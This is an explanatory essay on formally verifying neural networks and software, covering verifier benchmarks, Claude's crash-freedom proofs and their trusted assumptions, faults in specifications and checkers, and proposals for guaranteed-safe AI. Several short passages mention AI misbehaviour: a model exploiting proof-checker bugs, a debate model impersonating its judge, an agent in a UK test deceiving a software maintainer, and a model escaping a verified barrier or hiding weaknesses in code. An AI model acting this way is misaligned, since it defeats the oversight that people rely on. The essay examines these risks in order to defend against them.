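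The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks. The image questions are about whether slight changes to the pixels can alter the network's answer.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
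| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has improved greatly. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed more than four and a half days of computing to prove one property for 41 of the networks, and their program ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions within the time limit, proving 139 and refuting 47. Faster hardware must account for part of the improvement.

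The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If the allowed changes are small enough, most neurons in a very large network stay on one side of zero, so the verifier needs few splits. The largest network also had only 18 questions. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who set the transformer questions had removed those that a simple method could prove or an attack could refute.

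Each proof about an image covers only slight alterations of that image, not other images of the same kind of object. Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this tends to lower accuracy. One network in the competition, trained this way to sort small pictures into ten classes, classified 83.5% of them correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the pictures that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. It reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%.

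Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they usually have to trust a claimed proof unless another program finds a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the small transformers, while the winner managed 123. Ladner and colleagues note that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, so the result could be due to a better method or a bug. Eight of the 13 competing programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. A longer-term goal of the competition is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

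Such checking would matter even more for verifiers written by AI. Developers used Claude Code to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error.

### What has been proved about transformers

Language models are also transformers, but they are far larger than the ones in the competition, which had two or three layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. It examines whether the model's behaviour stays the same when the numbers representing the input words change slightly.

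The changes were at most 0.002 for each number, which the researchers estimate is 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn one word into its nearest neighbour. The certified region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each, although a search for counterexamples had found none in 90.9% of cases. The results for the whole model depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety, so they are good evidence but not a proof.

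Frontier models are probably at least a thousand times larger than the small GPT-2, and their answers can run to thousands of words, each depending on those before it. A useful guarantee would also have to cover every request that users might make. Nobody is close to proving such a guarantee with present methods.

### Using interpretability to shorten proofs

Some researchers hope to reduce the computation by first understanding how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on a one-layer transformer trained to pick the largest of several numbers, aiming to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, the share of all possible lists it gets right.

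The direct proof is to run the model on every list, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. Suppose the model works by giving the most attention to the largest number and copying it. A proof can then check how the model divides its attention within groups of three numbers. There are only about 262,000 such groups, and that number doesn't grow as the lists get longer.

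Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. The method also tests explanations, since a wrong or incomplete one leads to a weak bound on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general way to grade explanations from interpretability research, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses it.

The main obstacle is the part of the network's behavior that the explanation does not cover. A trained network's weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. If 1,000 of them each shift the output by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a shift of 10. If their signs were random, the typical total would be only about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for an estimate of the typical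 case. That could work on larger models, but it would give up the certainty of a safety proof, which is meant to exclude even a rare input on which the irregularities all shift the output in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues used proof to check a finding from interpretability. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2, components that move information between words, as both spotting a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested the heads on 60 sentences, trying to prove that each head's main target stayed the same under small changes to the input. They could prove this in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. An explanation that treats the two heads alike might therefore hold for the examples studied but fail on slightly different inputs.

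### Exact arithmetic and the deployed program

A proof about the network may not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft, because most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact and computers round. More computing power would not fix this. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many neural networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. If a proof shows that one piece of advice scores only a millionth of a point higher than another, rounding could reverse their order in flight.

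Verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the build-up of rounding errors in their program and corrected it when necessary, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

Earlier editions of the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software and required its input to meet the conditions exactly. This makes the scoring repeatable, but a borderline case might still give a different result on another machine.

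Engineers can guard against rounding errors by proving a property with a margin larger than any possible error. They can also analyse the final code, which may reveal bugs introduced by converting the network from one format to another. The software around the network needs its own proofs, and the methods for these are more mature.

### Correct answers that end in a collision

A correct proof can still leave out what matters for safety. In the property about head-on intruders, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. They will meet in less than a second, so a turn can hardly help. Advising a turn is still better than advising the drone to stay on course, but safety depends on the advice the drone received much earlier.

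Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They counted any approach within 500 feet horizontally, with no vertical separation, as a collision. From every such position, they worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft more than 60,000 feet apart.

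To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. When they couldn't prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer, and eventually found encounters in which the original networks also led to a collision. With tighter limits on the drone's speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. The networks were an early prototype, so this doesn't show that any aircraft in service is dangerous. But by then researchers had spent five years proving properties of these networks one decision at a time.

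### What engineers at CERN still need

The particle physics laboratory CERN is considering using neural networks to control equipment such as cooling towers. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe what the laboratory's engineers would need before relying on these controllers.

Formal verification starts with a requirement that has only one possible meaning. "The temperature should stabilise around 30°C" describes what a plant is meant to do, while "the temperature must never go above 60°C" is a safety requirement. Newer technical standards recommend that a safety engineer derive such a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turn it into concrete limits, and a specialist in formal methods translate those limits into logic. The three usually have to repeat these steps several times because each uses different terms.

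Katz and colleagues found that 35 of 36 ACAS Xu networks broke a rule that "carry on" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the rule needed correcting. Another counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining.

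The engineers also need guarantees that hold over time, but a controller's output changes the plant, which changes the controller's next input. Induction is one way to handle this feedback. Suppose a verifier proves that whenever the temperature is at most 55°C, the network's command will keep it at or below 55°C one step later. If the plant starts below 55°C, it will then be at or below 55°C at every later step, and the remaining five degrees allow for what happens between steps. The verifier therefore only has to check a single step, which the programs in the competition can do. One benchmark contained 12 questions of this type, and the winner settled them all, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six.

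Those systems had between two and six variables, but Fink and colleagues describe finding a suitable limit for a large network as an open research problem. The proof also needs a mathematical description of the plant, which may become inaccurate as a pump wears out. None of the methods they compare is at once scalable, expressive and able to handle feedback. Their process therefore includes monitoring the controller once it is in use. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet consider neural networks for safety functions, so even a complete proof would not give CERN's engineers an established route to approval.

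### Properties without a formal definition

Temperature limits are at least easy to write down, but to prove that a language model is honest, someone would have to define which answers count as dishonest in every possible conversation. A false statement isn't a lie if the model has made a mistake, so the definition would have to refer to what the model represents as true, as well as to the facts. Faster verifiers would not help, because nobody knows how to write this definition as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs.

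A developer could instead require something measurable, for example that a probe trained to detect deception never gives a high score. A verifier might one day prove this for a limited set of inputs. But the proof would cover only the probe's score, so it would not rule out lies that the probe misses.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much a substitute can leave out. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so one of the two classifiers has to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The researchers who built the benchmark generated paraphrases of each question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

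The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 properties across this classifier and a similar one for medical questions, and refuted the other 662. The refutations may be harmless, because a box can contain points that match no real sentence. The proofs may not cover every way a user can phrase the question, because some phrasings can fall outside the box. Even if the classifier always recognises the question, the chatbot could still answer that it is human.

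## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

Nobody can define exactly which of a language model's answers are dishonest, but a crash is easy to define. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved that test programs for 123 software libraries cannot crash on any input up to a fixed size. A computer checked the proofs, so people don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, but they do have to trust the statement that Claude proved and the description of the machine it refers to. Recent bugs in verified software have mostly been in parts like these rather than in the proved code.

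### How a proof checker works

Verifying a program with a machine-checked proof requires a specification, a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker. Lean and Rocq are two widely used systems for writing and checking such proofs. Each is built around a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

Consider a function that returns the largest number in a list L:

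- if L has a single element x, return x;
- if L is x followed by a shorter list R, let m = largest(R), and return x if x ≥ m, or m otherwise.

A first attempt at a specification might be

largest(L) ≥ y for every y in L

The proof is by induction. The claim is true for a list of one element. For a longer list, we assume that it holds for R, so m ≥ y for every y in R. If x ≥ m, the function returns x, and x ≥ y because x ≥ m and m ≥ y. If x < m, the function returns m, which is at least as large as everything in R and larger than x. The kernel checks that each step has the right form. If the proof had concluded x ≥ y from x ≥ m and y ≥ m, the kernel would have rejected it.

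The function is correct, but the specification is incomplete. If the numbers are never negative, a function that adds up the list also satisfies it. For the list 3, 5, 2, this function returns 10, which is at least as large as every element, and the kernel would accept a proof of that. The specification also has to require that the result be in the list, so that only the right answer satisfies it.

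The kernel checks every step, so even an unreliable language model can write the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The kernel has nothing to compare the specification with, so a bad specification is more dangerous than a bad proof, which only wastes computing time.

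### What Claude proved

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Each library in the project has small test programs, called entry points, that pass an input to the library's code.

Anthropic and Theorem used these tests as ready-made specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic restated the tests' expected outcomes as properties of compiled programs. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Starting from existing tests was sensible because it left Claude less room to choose a property that was easy to prove.

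In outline, each theorem has the form

for every input d smaller than 64 MB, run(P, d) ends in a normal exit

where P is the compiled test program and "run" is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A normal exit excludes crashes, memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer, and failed assertions, which are checks that a programmer has written into the code. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. That matters more for security than for accidental faults, because an attacker needs just one bad input and can search for it.

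The theorem does not cover library functions that the test never calls, and it usually does not rule out wrong answers. For example, an image library could decode every photograph in the wrong colours and the test would still exit normally, unless it contained an assertion about the colours.

The proofs also rely on a description of the machine that allows only one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a program that contains all its library code in a single file. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs used RISC-V and a simpler C library called musl. A memory error in the shared source code would often show up on both kinds of machine, so the proofs are good evidence for ordinary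 users. But many libraries include separate, hand-optimised code for x86 and ARM, which a RISC-V build leaves out.

Leip shows how much harder the usual setting, x86 with glibc, is. The musl function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the glibc version for one recent x86 processor takes 316. Leip's team at the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have nevertheless proved a property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. Their theorem assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash before its main function begins.

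Claude also found bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). It patched them before completing the proofs, so those theorems apply only to the repaired code and give no assurance to anyone still using the old version.

People still have to check that each formal property matches its test and that the descriptions of the processor and Linux are accurate. Anthropic is publishing these trusted parts, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications that Claude could not prove. It has invited outsiders to check them.

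### Comparison with seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. It was long the standard example of what formal verification could achieve and of what it cost. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the figures as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. Anthropic said its project took a few weeks. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the amount of proof in the title, although one commentator puts it at a billion lines.

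At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. But this comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof establishes much more. It shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. A function that was meant to return the largest value but always returned zero would never crash, so it would pass the kind of test used for the 123 libraries, but it would fail a specification like seL4's.

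*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a Google project closer in ambition to seL4. The project proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

| Project | What the proofs establish | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
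| seL4 | The kernel does what its specification requires | 200,000 |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs exit normally on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million |
| Signal | The compiled code has the protocol's main security properties | 6.5 million |

The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. The prover agents worked on their own, but a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Specifications are the right place for human effort, but the trusted material is three times as long as seL4's code, and a mistake in any line could undermine the result.

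### Faults in the specification

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and formally verified. One implements FrodoKEM, an encryption method that comes in several sizes. Its code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The paper reports that every proof went through because the specification contained the same mistake. The smallest size also passed its ordinary tests, and only the published test answers for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

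A specification can also be so badly formed that anything satisfies it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from research by Cornish and colleagues. An AI system had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

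Such errors are common when AI writes the formal statement. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got Lean to accept 89.5% of its statements of graduate-level mathematics but captured the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time, so at least three in ten of the accepted statements meant something else. In another study, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the figures come from other researchers.

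People can also weaken a specification on purpose. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that when a proof fails, an organisation can either fix the code or relax the requirement until the proof succeeds. Relaxing the requirement is tempting under pressure to release a product, and it is hard to spot because it looks like an engineering decision.

A related fault occurs when a proof is about a description of the program and the description is wrong. Researchers asked Claude to model the part of the database etcd that keeps copies of data in agreement. It returned essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Descriptions written by leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. Working directly on compiled code avoids this fault, because the proof is about the actual instructions and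 only the machine still has to be described. The projects on the 123 libraries and Signal both worked this way.

### Faults in the surrounding software

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte restores the original. In April 2026 a researcher had a Claude agent attack the library without telling the agent that the code was verified. kirancodes reports in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the verified code.

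They did find two bugs outside the verified code. The first was in the part that reads a ZIP archive's headers, which had no proofs. The headers of a 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, including verified ones. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the calculation of its size overflowed, and the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. The program could then write far past the end of the block. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, but it did not affect the kernel that checks proofs.

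Mismatches between verified and unverified parts of a system are a particular concern for software that restricts AI agents. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes one such system, with machine-checked proofs about which actions an agent may take. On the 188th random test, the specification allowed a command that the running system refused, because two components used different names for the same permission. This error made the system too strict, but a similar one could give an agent a permission that the proof was supposed to rule out.

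### Faults in the description of the hardware

A proof about compiled code depends on a description of the processor, and these descriptions are long enough to contain errors. Researchers who recently verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, found 11 bugs in it and one in the formal description of the RISC-V processor.

A formal description of a processor can also be accurate but omit something an attacker can use. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, exploits the way modern processors guess which instructions come next. The guesses leave traces in the processor's memory cache, and an attacker can recover secret data from these traces by timing certain operations. A proof can't rule out such attacks if the description it relies on includes only the official effects of each instruction.

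### Faults in the checker

An error in the checker is potentially the worst kind, because it can turn a false proof into an accepted one. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports such errors in programs that check proofs about logical formulas. These programs are supposed to confirm that no assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. One checker accepted a "proof" of this for

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)

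which is satisfied whenever x₂ is true. The researchers also found a solver that produced a valid proof of the wrong problem, because it included conditions that the user had already withdrawn.

Other checkers have had similar problems. Chip designers use commercial programs to check that a circuit computes the same results as a reference design, and they rely on them when approving a chip for production. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), fuzzing exposed errors that let several major products "prove" false claims. The makers have since fixed these errors. *Keel* (2026) examines a checker designed to run inside the Linux kernel. A malformed proof of only 180 bytes could make this checker read from an invalid address.

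None of these is the kernel of Lean or Rocq, which many more people have examined. But a model trained to get proofs accepted may learn to exploit mistakes that the checker misses, whereas a mathematician is unlikely to make such a mistake by accident. The model in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment similarly learned to impersonate its judge. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind and routinely run them through a separate validation tool.

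### What proofs can do for AI safety

Proofs are a good way to secure code that AI writes, because people can't review it all. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly language for six processor families. Lean proofs show that each algorithm matches its specification and runs in a time that doesn't depend on secret data. A model could plant a weakness in such code only by hiding it in the specification or in something the proof doesn't cover, so reviewers have much less to search.

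Proofs can also secure the software that confines an AI agent. A kernel like seL4 has been proved to keep programs out of each other's memory, and a similar proof could show that a network gateway never forwards traffic to an unapproved address. Fatigue can weaken human review but not a proved barrier, which also works whether or not the model recognises a test. A capable model might still look for a way around the barrier through the runtime, the processor or a gap in the specification.

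The barrier also has to let some actions through. In the UK test of July 2026, the agent tried to deceive a software maintainer over an internet connection the testers had provided. Even a perfectly verified gateway would have delivered those messages if it allowed access to the project's website.

Such proofs also establish nothing about a language model's behaviour. The program that runs the model treats its weights as data, so a proof that the program never crashes holds whether the model is honest or deceptive. Proofs about the network itself are possible only for small networks and narrow properties.

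### Extending their reach

The most useful improvement would be better ways to check that a specification captures what people meant. One is to try to prove that a deliberately wrong program meets it. For the "largest" function, trying a program that returns the sum of the list would have revealed the missing condition at once. Another is to require an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which would have exposed the impossible x. Running the specification on published test answers would have caught the FrodoKEM error before anyone attempted a proof. *After Cheap Discovery* adds that organisations should review every change to a specification as carefully as a change to security-critical code.

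Formal descriptions of programs and machines need to be tested against the originals. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents translate the functions of Python's main implementation into Lean, line by line. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of the total, and the project has produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

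Further work on x86, ARM and multithreaded programs would bring the theorems closer to the software people run. Checkers also need stronger guarantees. Keel comes with a proof of its own soundness, and a second checker written by different people would make it harder to get a false proof accepted by exploiting a bug in the first.

Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the parts users must trust. This would make it clear that the proofs for the 123 libraries are about crashes under stated conditions, not correctness. Keles also thinks some software will never have a complete specification, and compares a user interface to a car seat, because no formula defines comfort. A database, in this comparison, is like the car's engine, because engineers can define what it must do.

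## The proposal for AI with guaranteed safety bounds

A proof about software covers only what happens inside a computer. Some researchers want to extend such proofs to the outside world by adding a mathematical description of an AI system's surroundings. They could then prove an upper limit on the probability that the system causes harm. The limit would be most useful where engineers already understand the surroundings well, as on a power grid, but it can't be more reliable than the description. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but this does little to make the description more accurate.

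### Three components, each with its own scale

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows how reliably the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens or an upper limit on its probability.

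Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 0 means that the component is missing.

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
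| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 4: a logical formula that uses neural networks to define some terms | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Under the proposal, only verifiers at level 8 or above count as giving strong guarantees. Level 8 is a search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered, and level 9 is a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

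People are too complicated for a model of them to be both accurate and readable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set. This is cautious, but the larger the set, the fewer systems the verifier can approve.

The proposal's eight examples vary greatly in difficulty. An AI that translates programs from one language to another mainly has to produce a program that does what the original did. An AI that diagnoses patients would need a world model of the human body.

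### How a gatekeeper would work

A gatekeeper is a checking system that stands between an AI and the equipment it controls. It checks what the AI proposes, so nobody has to understand how the AI works. In outline:

1. The AI proposes an action, or a controller that will choose actions, together with a certificate, which is evidence that the proposal is safe.
2. The gatekeeper checks the certificate against the world model and the specification, and rejects the proposal if the check fails.
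3. While an approved controller runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows.
4. If they disagree, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller, which brings the equipment to a safe state.
5. The approval expires after a fixed time, and the AI must then supply a new certificate.

The backup is necessary because simply switching the equipment off can be dangerous. The time limit makes the proof easier because the verifier has to check only what could happen within that time.

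### A power grid, from model to certificate

A grid's frequency rises when power stations supply more than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Suppose that an AI controls a large battery that must keep a small grid within 0.5 hertz of its normal 50. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A simple world model, updated every second, is

x′ = x + 0.02(u + d)

Here x is the present deviation from 50 hertz and x′ is the deviation one second later. The battery supplies u and everything else contributes an imbalance d, both in hundreds of megawatts. Nobody can predict d exactly, so the model allows any value from −5 to 5. This range covers demand 200 megawatts above forecast while one of the grid's two 300-megawatt power stations is out.

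The specification is that the chance of x leaving the range from −0.5 to 0.5 during the next day is at most one in a billion.

The controller is a neural network π that reads x and sets u. The verifier has to prove that for every x between −0.5 and 0.5,

−0.4 ≤ x + 0.02π(x) ≤ 0.4

At 50.5 hertz, for instance, the network must make the battery absorb at least 500 megawatts. The imbalance can then move the frequency by at most 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 hertz, so the next deviation is also between −0.5 and 0.5. If the frequency starts the day within the limits, it stays within them every second after that, as long as d stays within its limits.

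In this model, d leaves its range only if both power stations fail on the same day. If each fails on one day in 32,000 and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on a given day is 1/32,000², or just under one in a billion. The certificate consists of the proof about the network and this calculation.

A real grid has far more variables, and the safe range is no longer an obvious interval. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann expects that a direct proof for a network controlling a power grid may be infeasible, and proposes neural certificates instead. In one kind, the AI learns a function V of the grid's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average never rises from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. By the same reasoning, a gambler who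 starts with £1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000.

The AI does the computationally intensive search for V. The verifier only has to check one step at a time, though even that can be too hard for a large network.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to the grid only while the world model holds. If the chance of harm is at most ε when the model holds, and the model fails with probability δ, then

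P(harm) ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 ≤ ε + δ

The 1 is there because the proof provides no protection once the model fails. With ε at one in a billion and δ at 1%, the bound is about 1%. Halving δ would halve the bound, while making ε a thousand times smaller would barely change it.

The grid model could be wrong in several ways that would not invalidate the proof. It treats failures of the two power stations as independent, but a storm could knock out both. If they always failed together, the chance of losing both would be one in 32,000 instead of one in a billion. The model also omits the battery's charge. A battery that stores 1,000 megawatt-hours is empty after supplying 500 megawatts for two hours, and the controller can then do nothing about a shortage.

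Many model failures would do no harm, so the real risk may be well below the bound. But the proof doesn't provide δ, so an engineer has to estimate it from records and judgement. By the rule of three, about 300 independent days without a model failure would support a δ of 1%, while a δ of one in a billion would require three billion days. Testing therefore still can't practically show that failures are this rare, although engineers are now testing the grid model instead of the AI. This helps if several controllers can share one well-tested model, but a new controller may push the grid into conditions that the old records don't cover.

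Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for longer periods. If the model has at most a chance q of being wrong at each step, a proven controller stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With one-second steps and q at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day and 7.5% for 30 days. This decline is a good reason for approvals to expire.

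A monitor can reduce the damage from a wrong model. If the monitor and the backup controller safely handle 90% of the model's failures, the bound in the example falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. Neither can help when the harm comes before any visible sign that the model is wrong.

The estimate of δ also assumes that nothing is searching for the model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy measure of harm can match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises against it. A world model can fail in the same way. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the highest score may choose one that scores well only because the model is wrong about it.

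### The claim that proof is the only path

An earlier proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), set a stricter standard. It argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Under the proposal, powerful computers would refuse to run any program without a proof that it obeys agreed safety rules. Drones, laboratories and machines that make DNA would check proofs in the same way. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark explained that "provable" here means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

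The argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way and, if it is malicious, will use it.

This works for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but axioms describe only part of a physical machine and its surroundings. The lack of a proof then means that a violation occurs in some world consistent with the axioms, which may not be the real one. A violation that does exist may still be useless to an attacker. Nobody can prove that a stranger will never open a digital lock with a 128-bit key, because the stranger could guess the key, but the chance of a correct guess is about one in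 3.4 × 10³⁸. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, who also include Tegmark and Omohundro, is easier to defend because it accepts small probabilities.

Even some people who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone don't ask for proof that it is safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No" and gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that changes a protected cell of computer memory by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side. A proof based on the circuit diagram would have wrongly ruled this out. Omohundro instead concludes from Rowhammer that engineers should also model the electrical effects and prove that programs can't trigger them. That is a sensible way to deal with Rowhammer now, but engineers can't model an effect until someone has noticed it.

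### Objections about the physical world

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that neither proposal would produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only the program's internal logic. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

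Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that engineers have reliable models based on it. Such models have made bridges safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

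The bridges are good evidence that a model can support very reliable engineering, but the appeal to physics is weaker, because knowing the laws of physics doesn't mean anyone can compute their consequences for a human body. Omohundro points out that a proof doesn't always need a simulation, since the conservation of energy limits how far a spring can swing at any time in the future. Engineers can often design machines to have such simple limits, but nobody knows of one for the effects of a chatbot's advice.

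Dickson's second objection is that some threats are too complex to model. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to design only molecules that are provably safe for humans. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds made the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), comparing the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

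Omohundro answered that a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved authority, and erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. It then wouldn't have to judge what is harmful. This is the best of the replies, because engineers could plausibly verify this requirement, while nobody can check the original one. But Omohundro gives up the original claim, since the machine would provably obey the authority and biologists would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

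The third objection is that even a perfect model needs data on the present state of whatever it describes. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

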